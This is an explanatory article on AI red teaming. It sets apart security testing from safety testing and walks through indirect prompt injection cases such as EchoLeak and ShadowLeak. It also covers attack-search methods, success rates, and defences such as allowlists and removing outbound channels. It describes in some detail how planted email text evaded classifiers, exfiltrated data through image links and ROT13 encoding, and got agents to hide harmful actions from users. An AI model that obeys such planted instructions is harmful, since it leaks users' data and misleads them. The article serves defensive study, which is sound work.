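# AI security red teaming and AI safety red teaming of model outputs

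## What red teaming means and how AI came to have two versions

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI product fail so that its makers learn how it fails before anyone else does. Companies and governments use the term for two kinds of work, often without specifying which they mean. Security red teaming simulates an adversary who wants to reach a product's data, functions or infrastructure. Safety red teaming looks for inputs that lead a chatbot, or the model behind it, to produce harmful content.

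An assistant that summarises a user's email shows the difference between security and safety red teaming. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of testing at Microsoft, uses such a product as its worked example. A security tester checks whether an outsider who can do nothing except send an email could use the assistant to steal the contents of the mailbox. A safety tester checks whether the summary itself could harm the person reading it, for instance by adding a slur that no correspondent wrote, or by giving dangerous advice to someone whose messages show that they are in distress. A good result on one test is no evidence about the other, because an assistant that writes harmless summaries can still leak every message it reads.

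### The model and the product around it

The assistant is built around a large language model, a trained network that turns an input (the text of the emails and an instruction to summarise them) into an output (the summary). The model doesn't contain the mailbox or its password, so other software logs in with permissions the user granted, fetches the messages and places them in the model's input. That software may also filter the summary before displaying it, and it probably keeps a log. The AI system or product is all of this together, including the computers that host it. If the assistant can also take actions with tools, such as sending replies or running code, it is an agent.

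Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the products they have tested along this line. They use "models" for those that a customer reaches directly through a cloud service, and "systems" for the assistants, plugins and other applications built on top of models. The division matters because the same model can be used in products with very different risks. In one of their examples, a model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records in a hospital, where a failure would do much more harm.

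Google's Fabian and Crisp (2023) similarly warned in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* that an attack that is fairly benign against an isolated model can be catastrophic once the model is part of a product with access to sensitive data. For example, a trick that makes a bare model ignore its instructions produces some odd text, but the same trick used on the email assistant could give an attacker access to a mailbox.

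Testing can therefore miss problems in either the model or the system around it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack developed against a model alone may not work on the finished product, and that testers who ignore the filters, databases and cloud resources around the model will overlook weaknesses an adversary could use. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of an application that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. Prompting the model alone will not expose a fault in that exchange.

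Security testers mostly work on systems and safety testers on models. But a security tester may attack the model directly to extract private data it memorised in training, and a safety tester may work on a finished chatbot with all its filters running.

### From war games to computer security

Accounts of the name's origin differ by about 150 years. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. Fabian and Crisp follow Micah Zenko, a national security scholar, who traced the term to the United States in the early 1960s. The Pentagon was then evaluating strategic decisions with simulations developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and red stood for the Soviet Union. Both accounts can be right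 if the use of red for the enemy came from Prussia and the term "red team" came later, from the United States.

Military red teaming has always included more than attacks. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, a 2003 report to the Pentagon, a task force counted playing devil's advocate as red teaming along with playing the adversary. Zenko, who interviewed more than 200 practitioners for a book, sorted their methods into simulations, alternative analysis (building the best case against the prevailing view) and vulnerability probes, in which testers attempt a break-in. At the book's launch, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* event, he described government testers who tried to carry fake guns and explosives through screening at six US airports and succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. He argued for employing such people because an institution's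 staff come to share its assumptions, so it cannot evaluate its own work. The boundaries of the term were still in dispute. A reviewer for NDU Press (2017), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, praised the book but complained of "a small problem of definitions."

Computer security adopted the probe in particular. Majumdar and colleagues date this to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up red teams to assess classified systems, and note that similar groups of hired experts were called "tiger teams" in the 1990s. Many of the people with the necessary skills were hackers whom governments and the press had treated as criminals. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes how these hackers became employees and consultants over the same period, and cites the US Senate's 1998 invitation to the hacker collective L0pht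 to testify on security as a marker of the change.

### Red team exercises and penetration tests

Security professionals distinguish a red team exercise from a penetration test, though outsiders often treat them as the same thing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team exercise* as "a simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions" or business processes, carried out under realistic conditions to assess the security of the organisation as well as its systems. Under one of NIST's definitions of *penetration testing*, assessors "typically working under specific constraints" try to defeat a system's security features.

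Suppose the company behind the email assistant orders both a penetration test and a red team exercise. The penetration testers receive a list of the servers and login pages in scope, spend two weeks working through it, and report the flaws they find. The red team receives an objective, such as reading the finance director's mail, and chooses its own route. It might break into a server, or call the help desk and pose as an employee who has lost a password. The US federal security control on red team exercises, in the copy at ATO Pathways, explicitly allows for approaches by email and telephone, looking over someone's shoulder, and personal conversation.

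The exercise also tests the defenders. The company's security staff may have no warning of it, and the results include whether they noticed the intrusion and how they responded. Fabian and Crisp say the goals of Google's exercises include improving detection and letting defending teams practise handling a real attack.

Penetration testing and red teaming can use the same tools and techniques. Another NIST definition describes penetration testers as mimicking real attacks on live systems with the software that actual attackers use. The two differ in scope and in what they examine, since a penetration test examines a defined target and a red team exercise examines an organisation's ability to withstand an opponent. Very little of what is now called AI red teaming would meet that description of a red team exercise, and much of the security work would also fall short of it.

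### Attacks on machine learning before chatbots

Security specialists were attacking AI well before chatbots became popular. They targeted classical machine-learning systems, most of which sorted things into categories, such as phishing or legitimate emails and permitted or prohibited photographs. Microsoft's AI red team, founded in 2018, began with conventional security flaws and with evasion attacks on such models.

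In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to make the model produce a wrong output. Fabian and Crisp describe a picture that any person would see as a dog but that a model labels as a cat. The attacker may not need access to the target model, because such attacks transfer reasonably well from one model to another. Someone who wants to get a prohibited photograph past a social network's filter can make small changes to it until a substitute model misclassifies it, then upload the result.

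Other attacks interfere with the model itself. In another of Fabian and Crisp's scenarios, a student gains access to a model that grades essays and trains it a little further so that it gives the top mark to any essay containing the word "Serendipity".

Real attackers often use cruder methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages, possibly crafted to deceive, that had evaded a machine-learning phishing detector. Their creators had cropped and masked images and stretched company logos, and apparently didn't need advanced mathematics.

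In October 2020, Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published a shared catalogue of such techniques with 11 other organisations. They called it the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix and modelled it on the catalogues that security teams already used for ordinary intrusions. It has been called ATLAS since 2021.

In all of these cases, somebody gains from the model's error. The label "legitimate" is itself harmless, and the damage comes from the phishing email it lets through. A tester could therefore treat a classifier like a lock or a firewall, as a control an adversary wants to get past.

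### How the word came to cover harmful text

Generative models changed what could go wrong because people would read their output. Singh and colleagues connect the testing of that output to social media moderation, which has a history outside computer security. During the 2010s, platforms had more harassment, extremism and disinformation than their staff could review, so they relied on users to flag offensive posts, automated detection and low-paid contract workers. A chatbot's offensive material comes from the company's own product. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that chatbot output therefore needs to meet a higher standard than user posts, because readers may take it as the company speaking.

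Developers combined the older methods in 2022. Before ChatGPT's release that November, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published work in which experts, paid crowdworkers or other language models searched for inputs that made a model produce harmful output. All three called this red teaming. They kept the security vocabulary, calling a prompt an "attack" even when no one was breaking into a system.

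That borrowing fits some of the work better than the rest. A user who tries to trick a chatbot into writing abuse is an opponent of a sort, but many harmful outputs reach benign users who asked an ordinary question. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore have their testers play a typical chatbot user as well as a scammer. Testing for ordinary users was unfamiliar to practitioners trained to imitate an enemy, one of whom told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

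ChatGPT then brought the term to the public. Before its release, according to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI knew of red teaming unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity. Within a year, the DEF CON hacker conference held a large public exercise, in August 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI, in October. The order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as structured testing for "flaws and vulnerabilities", and the first examples it gave were harmful or discriminatory outputs. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, uses the same wording in its *Glossary of Terms*.

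Other official definitions are broader. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry keeps the flaws and vulnerabilities but drops the examples, so it covers both trying to steal someone's email and trying to elicit a slur. The US defence department's glossary at AI.mil calls the phrase an "evolving term" for any of a number of testing exercises.

Some people tried to keep separate terms for the two activities. In July 2023 Fabian and Crisp reserved "red teaming" for simulating an attacker who pursues a specific goal from start to finish. They preferred "adversarial testing" for the search for prompts that produce undesirable results, which they regarded as a job for the engineers who build a product. But by 2025, according to CSET, many people took "AI red team" to mean a group of testers trying to get unwanted outputs from a generative model.

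Some security specialists have come to resent this use of the term. One told Singh and colleagues that his community looks at work on fairness, transparency and ethics and says "that's not really red-teaming." The history only partly supports this objection. The security meaning itself narrowed a broader military one, and Majumdar and colleagues complain that both cybersecurity and AI testers have reduced an exercise in critical thinking to an adversarial contest. The specialists have a stronger case about what is being tested. Earlier red teams examined an organisation's plans or defences, whether they played the Soviet Union, argued the opposite case or carried a fake gun through an airport. A person who types prompts into a chatbot and checks the answers against a list of prohibited content is examining a model's output.

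### What "safety" means here

"Safety" has a narrow meaning here. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use it for the generation of illegal and harmful content, such as hate speech, material that encourages violence or self-harm, and child abuse content. Their security category covers harms such as data theft, data manipulation and password theft, as well as attacks on the model itself. Elsewhere, "AI safety" can mean almost any effort to prevent harm from AI, including security work. Singh and colleagues deliberately use the term broadly, so "safety red teaming" may mean something different in their work than in Microsoft's.

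Developers and governments also use "red teaming" for tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities, specifically whether it could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. CSET attributes this work to national security concerns. These tests measure what a model is able to do, while safety red teaming checks whether a chatbot will give out prohibited material despite its safeguards. A chatbot can fail the safety test even if it has no information that would help someone build a weapon.

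CSET finds that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", the technical name for measuring what a model can do. This measurement depends partly on facts outside the model. For example, how much a model would help someone attack a computer network depends on the attacker's existing skill, how they use the model, and which network they target. Prompting the model alone reveals nothing about that network.

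## Security red teaming of an AI product

Security red teaming starts from what an adversary could gain from a product, so testers need to know what the product can read and do before they choose an attack. They set this out in a threat model, which describes who might attack, what the attackers want, what access they have and what the company needs to protect.

### The parts of a security test

Suppose a company's finance director uses the email assistant. The asset is the contents of her mailbox, and the adversary is a fraudster whose only access is the ability to email her. The attack path runs from his email, through the model, to a channel that carries data out of the company. The impact is a loss of confidentiality.

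Security also covers integrity, which is lost when an attacker alters data or actions, and availability, which is lost when legitimate users can't reach a service or their own data. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that confidentiality, integrity and availability still apply to AI systems but now cover additional assets, such as training data and a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). An attack on the email assistant can cause harm without stealing anything. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, include a test in which a marketing email contains instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user could miss the deadline even though the message is still in the mailbox.

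The access that testers assume an attacker has strongly affects what they find. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes an adversary who can't write the user's request but can plant text in something the model will retrieve. He may know roughly what the user will ask, but he doesn't know the private data he hopes to steal. While preparing his text, he either sees only the model's outputs or can also estimate the probability the model assigns to each one. These estimates make it easier to find a working attack, so results obtained with them may overstate what an ordinary fraudster could do.

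### From rules of engagement to a fix

An engagement begins with a written agreement, called the rules of engagement, on what the testers may attack, which methods they may use and when they must stop. For the email assistant, the rules might require test mailboxes filled with invented messages and prohibit attacks on the mail provider's own servers. The testers and the product's owner then agree on the threat model. Sinha and colleagues recommend estimating at this point how much each asset is worth to the business and how likely an attacker is to target it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also start with possible impacts and work backwards to the routes an adversary could take, so that the findings are more likely to concern real risks.

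The testers then scan the product, listing the services it uses, its software versions, the sources the model reads from and the tools it can call. They analyse this list for weaknesses and try to exploit the promising ones. Some may turn out to be harmless. For example, if the assistant follows an instruction in an email but cannot send anything out, the testers have found a flaw in the model but no data leak.

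The report describes the steps of the attack, the weaknesses that made it possible and the impact. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, the report should also include the number of attempts and how many succeeded. The product team then fixes the weaknesses, and the testers repeat the attack and variations on it. Outside researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the company privately and delay publication while it works on a fix.

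Some AI flaws have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues suggest reporting such a flaw as a class of vulnerability and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. A company can then close a report about one malicious email without claiming to have fixed the flaw it exploited.

Published research rarely covers this whole process. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about conventional cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work, scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploiting ordinary software, and none of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. Companies may do more than these papers describe, since researchers tend to publish new attacks and leave out routine preparation.

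### Three findings in the Microsoft paper

Bullwinkel and colleagues give two security findings from their own operations and cite another from outside Microsoft. In one operation, they tested an application that used generative AI to process video. They scanned the services it relied on and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for reading and converting video. An attacker could upload a malicious playlist file, which lists where to fetch the parts of a video, and make the application's server send requests to internal resources. The response could reveal details of those resources to the attacker, who had no direct access to them. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery, a problem that was familiar long before generative AI.

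The product team responded without changing the model. It updated FFmpeg to remove the known flaw and moved it into an isolated environment with no access to network resources, which limits the damage if FFmpeg turns out to have another flaw.

Another operation chained several weaknesses to extract private user data. The testers wrote prompts in a language with little training text to identify Python functions inside the product. They then planted instructions in material the product would read, which led the model to write a script that ran those functions. When the testers executed the script, it sent out the data. They wrote all the prompts by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how the product team fixed this, but blocking any one step would have stopped the attack. The last step was probably the most useful one to block, because a product that never runs model-written code with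 access to private data is also safe from other attacks that end the same way.

Weiss and colleagues reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot and inferred what users had been discussing. A chatbot typically sends its answer as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word, as the model produces them. Encryption hides the text of each token but can leave its length visible to someone watching the network traffic, and the attack used the sequence of lengths to reconstruct the answer. It didn't depend on any flaw in the model, and according to Bullwinkel and colleagues only more secure transmission could mitigate it. For example, a service can pad its messages so that their size no longer reveals the length of each token.

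### Why a model follows instructions in an email

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email, and the model follows them against its user's interest. This differs from a jailbreak, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its content rules.

The attack works because the email assistant combines the developer's instructions, the director's request for a summary and the text of her messages into a single sequence of tokens. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The model has learned to follow instructions written in ordinary language, so it can follow the ones in the fraudster's email.

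Conventional software has better protection against injection attacks. In an SQL injection attack, for example, someone types a database command into a form that expects a name or a postcode. A programmer can prevent this by checking that the entry has the right format, or by sending it to the database separately from the program's own command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in their case study *EchoLeak* that format checks don't work reliably on prompts, because natural language has no fixed structure. Normal emails also contain requests, so a filter can't reject every email that contains one.

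Developers can put labels around the email text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says such labels are useful but do not create "a hard security boundary". The labels are also text in the model's input, and the model may give more weight to the email.

It's also difficult to define what the model should ignore. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that a system can't identify hostile text by checking whether it changed the model's behaviour, because legitimate information does that too. For example, an email saying that a meeting has moved to Thursday should change the director's summary. If another email asks her to forward a contract, the assistant should include the request in the summary but not forward anything, unless she has asked it to handle such requests.

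*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that hostile data can corrupt the details of an action, such as its destination, even when the agent follows no outside instructions. For example, if the director asks the assistant to send a file to the address in the latest invoice, and the fraudster wrote that invoice, the assistant will follow her request and send the file to him.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested whether a successful injection overcomes a model's reluctance to reveal a secret or whether the model fails to recognise the request as a leak. They gave an agent a fake secret, told it to keep the secret confidential and asked it to summarise a web page. When the page openly asked for the secret in ten different ways, OpenAI's GPT-4o never leaked it. They then changed the wording so that the secret appeared to be, for instance, a signature that the agent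 had to attach to its work. Across eight such wordings, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials. Removing the confidentiality rule raised this only to 38.1%, a difference within the margin of error. The rule therefore had little effect, and Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the planted instruction as part of its task. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be less susceptible to these wordings.

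Training can teach a model to recognise many attacks, but nobody can list every possible wording in advance. Shi and colleagues describe the academic consensus that this kind of vulnerability is "not fully solvable" through training alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that designers should assume a model given untrusted input may produce any output, including any private information in the input.

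### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was an attack of this kind on Microsoft's Copilot, which businesses were already using. Researchers at Aim Security built the attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Copilot could read an employee's emails and files, and the attacker only needed to send that employee an email. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from Aim's published account.

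Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, so the attackers phrased their email as an ordinary request to its human recipient. They also included a line telling the reader not to mention the email, which kept Copilot from citing it as a source. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.

The planted instructions led Copilot to put sensitive information into a web address and include that address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed ordinary external links from answers, but it missed a format in which the address appears separately, at the end of the text. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the attackers made the address refer to an image, which the employee's application tried to load automatically.

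The application also loaded images only from approved domains, and the attackers' server wasn't among them. However, the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any address it received. The attackers routed the image request through Teams, and the data reached their server without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't need to do anything. The flaw became public in June. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's changes included removing images and links in the missed format from external content before Copilot reads it. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database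 gave it 7.5.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, discovered in February 2024, that let a phishing email make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. That attack did require a click, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Criminals have since started using hidden instructions too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people reading them.

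### How often the attack works

Published success rates for indirect prompt injection range from below 1% to nearly 100%. Much of the variation comes from how hard the testers tried and what they counted as a success.

CAISI tested agents with AgentDojo, an open framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI used the version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which had been among the best at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks. The strongest standard attack succeeded against it 11% of the time.

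CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using a random selection of the workspace tasks and keeping the rest for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had developed them only for the workspace. The low initial figure had measured the model's resistance to known attacks, and a real attacker wouldn't be limited to those.

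Google automated the search for new attacks. Shi and colleagues describe the attacker's problem mathematically. Let *u* be the user's request, *d* the private data and *x* the text that the attacker plants. The model *M* receives all three. A scoring function *A* equals 1 if the model's output contains a correctly formed command that sends *d* to the attacker, and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker looks for the text with the highest expected score:

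*x\** = arg max over *x* of E[*A*(*M*(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d*)]

The expectation E is an average over possible requests and private data, because the attacker has to write *x* without knowing either. Shi and colleagues searched for *x* using invented conversations that contained passport numbers, social security numbers or password reset tokens. They then tested the best *x* on conversations they hadn't used in the search.

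"Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections" reports three main search methods. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a program generates many attack texts and keeps developing those that bring the model closest to the command the attacker wants. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make success more likely. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one method succeeded on more than 70% of test conversations in every setting. An effective attack cost less than $10 to create.

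Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks paired with correct responses. The table gives the success rates for stealing a passport number before and after this training.

| Where the attacker planted the text | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
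| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training almost eliminated attacks that used random tokens but was much less effective against those in natural language. Google had included the email function in the training but not the calendar function, which may be why TAP still succeeded so often with calendar events. In a less demanding test, Shi and colleagues reused attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one, and they say that relying on this result would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness. All of these figures are for the model alone, and the rates for an actual user would be different because Google's products have further protections.

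Public competitions test models against many people with different ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one where almost 2,000 participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user.

Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition limited to indirect attacks. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools such as email, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent perform a harmful action and also hide this from the user in its final response. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the response.

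Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. CAISI, one of the research partners, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to attack. Both models now have successors, so the figures describe the state of the field in late 2025.

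The rates from this competition aren't estimates of how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single opportunity. But the rates are averages over all attempts, including poor ones, whereas a real attacker could practise first and send only the best email. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. The rates are lower than those in the earlier competition, but this doesn't show that models improved, because the two competitions used different models and scenarios and the later one required concealment.

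### Why a low rate may not be enough

Suppose the model in the email assistant obeys a hidden instruction only 1% of the time. A fraudster who sends one email will probably fail, but email is cheap and he can send 300. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is:

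1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Better training that reduced the rate to 0.1% would lower the fraudster's chance to about 26%, but he could get back to 95% by sending about 3,000 emails. The attack would still be possible, but needing ten times as many emails could deter some attackers and makes it more likely that someone notices them.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but CAISI's results show that this assumption can be wrong. CAISI tried five attack tasks, with an average success rate of 57%, 25 times each. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, each task would almost certainly succeed at least once in 25 tries, but the actual average was 80%. Some tasks were much harder than others, and repeating an attack that almost never works adds little. Sending the same email 300 times could fail every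 time if the model reliably detects the attack.

An attacker can respond by changing the wording. Rahman and Kim tested five wordings of one attack on GPT-4o, with success rates that ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried two different wordings, chosen at random, would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once, and three would raise the chance to 96%. These figures are higher than the formula predicts for a 52% success rate, because an attacker who never repeats a wording soon reaches one that works. With only five wordings, the exact percentages don't mean much. But assuming that attempts are independent can evidently overstate the risk when an attacker repeats himself and understate it when he learns from failure.

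### Fixing the model and fixing the system

A model fix makes the model less likely to follow a hidden instruction, while a system fix limits what can happen if it does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly distinguishes analysing what can reach an agent from containing what the agent can then access.

Fixes to the model include training, as Google has done, and adding warnings to the prompt. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0. Some altered the prompt, and others tried to detect attacks. They tested each defence against their three search methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed with the defence in place did at least as well as attacks developed without it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) likewise found that adaptive attacks could bypass published defences.

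Combining defences helped. In the calendar scenario, a warning not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. The same warning on the specially trained Gemini 2.5 reduced it to 6.2%. That is a large improvement on 94.6%, but a fraudster with 300 emails could still expect to succeed. The warning could also interfere with legitimate work, since users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

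Rahman and Kim compared model fixes and system fixes in the same experiment. SecAlign, a method of training models to resist injection, still allowed leaks in 32.5% of trials. A filter that looked for the secret in outgoing messages failed whenever the agent encoded it with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. A list of permitted destinations reduced leaks to zero. Splitting the agent into one part that read the web page and another that held the secret also eliminated leaks, but the split agent completed only 90% of its legitimate tasks.

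The experiment used GPT-4o and several small models, so the 32.5% may not apply to current systems. The zero for permitted destinations is more general because it follows from the design. If the software blocks data sent to the attacker's address, it doesn't matter how persuasive the attacker's text was. But the agent also can't send anything to a legitimate destination that isn't on the list.

For the email assistant, this means removing the outbound channel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the principle: "An agent that cannot send email cannot be hijacked into sending email." If the assistant only needs to summarise messages, its developers can remove its permission to send them and stop the application from loading external images or links in a summary. The model might still obey the fraudster's instruction 1% of the time, so it would probably do so at least once in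 300 attempts. But the mailbox wouldn't leak, because the summary containing the mailbox data would appear only on the director's screen.

Finding every channel through which data can leave is difficult. EchoLeak got past a list of approved domains because one of them would forward requests to other addresses. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack that sent data out through a calendar rather than email or the web. Instructions in a calendar invitation caused Gemini to write a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' settings. Google has since fixed the flaw.

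OpenAI had a comparable problem with the isolated environments in which ChatGPT runs code. These environments had no direct internet access, but those belonging to different accounts could all reach the same internal service for installing software. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point passed a victim's email data to another account through notes attached to items in that service. OpenAI has closed this channel.

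Microsoft fixed three more leaks in Copilot between September and November 2026, all of which began with an email that the recipient didn't have to open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a summary of BleepingComputer's reporting, data could get out through an image address, a link to a saved file or code. The researchers knew of no real attacks. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the environment that ran the code, but the block didn't work. Testers therefore need to check that a block works in practice, and check again when developers add a feature that could carry data out.

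Monitoring may not catch data leaving through a channel that the developers missed. In an attack called ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email caused ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to collect information from a connected Gmail account and send it to an attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in records kept by the user's browser or employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

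Blocking every outbound channel still leaves attacks that don't need one. The fraudster's email could make the assistant omit an important message or give the director a false account of what a supplier wrote. It could also add a phone number for her to call, and she might then give him the information herself. Restricting the assistant's permissions prevents some of this, since an assistant that can't change the mailbox can't mark a message as read. But a summary must depend on the content of the emails, so protecting its accuracy still requires a model that can recognise an email written to manipulate it.

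## Safety red teaming of what a model says

Safety testers examine what a model writes or draws, whether or not anyone has attacked it. They work from a harm policy, which defines the outputs the developer considers harmful. People or programs write probing inputs, which are requests and conversations that seem likely to produce such outputs. A judge, either a person or a program, then decides whether each output breaks the policy. The testing produces a set of harmful examples for the developer to fix, or a rate, such as the share of inputs that led to harmful outputs.

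For the email assistant, the policy might prohibit summaries that add insults, give dangerous medical advice or encourage self-harm. A tester could invent several hundred mailboxes, some with family arguments or messages from someone in distress, and have the assistant summarise each one. The judge would soon need more detailed rules, for example on whether a summary may repeat a slur that a correspondent used. Without them, two judges could score the same summary differently.

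*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes these parts mathematically. A system *L* receives a prompt *P* and returns the response *L*(*P*). An ideal judge *s*, such as an expert who applies the policy perfectly, gives the response a 1 if it is harmful and a 0 if it isn't. Testers can rarely have an expert read everything, so they use a practical judge *J* that makes mistakes. They want to know *α*, the probability that *s* equals 1 for the kind of prompt they care about, but they measure the average of *J* over the prompts they wrote. The measurement can be wrong because the prompts are unrepresentative or because *J* disagrees with *s*.

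### The two studies from 2022

Much of current practice goes back to two studies from 2022, one with human testers and one in which a language model wrote the tests. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's exercise with human testers from start to finish.

Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It told them to "make the AI behave badly", warned them about sensitive content and suggested some topics. Each tester wrote a short description of the planned attack and then talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the assistant gave two responses, and the tester chose the more harmful one. After the conversation, the tester rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers on Mechanical Turk received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each task of five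 conversations.

Offering testers two responses gave them twice as many chances to see harmful behaviour and produced thousands of pairs in which a person had marked one response as worse. Ganguli and colleagues used these pairs to train a preference model, a second model that scored how harmless a response was.

The testers worked with assistants of four types, each in three sizes, and were not told which one they had. The first was a plain language model. The second had a prompt containing examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third generated 16 responses and offered the two that a preference model scored as least harmful (rejection sampling). The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce responses that the preference model scored highly.

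The testers made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful. The example conversations in the prompt made almost no difference, although they had seemed to work well in Anthropic's earlier tests with a fixed set of prompts. Rejection sampling was the most effective protection, but the assistants that used it often avoided harm by being evasive.

Larger RLHF assistants were harder to attack according to the preference model's scores, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The improvement appeared only in the scores that the RLHF assistants had been trained to maximise.

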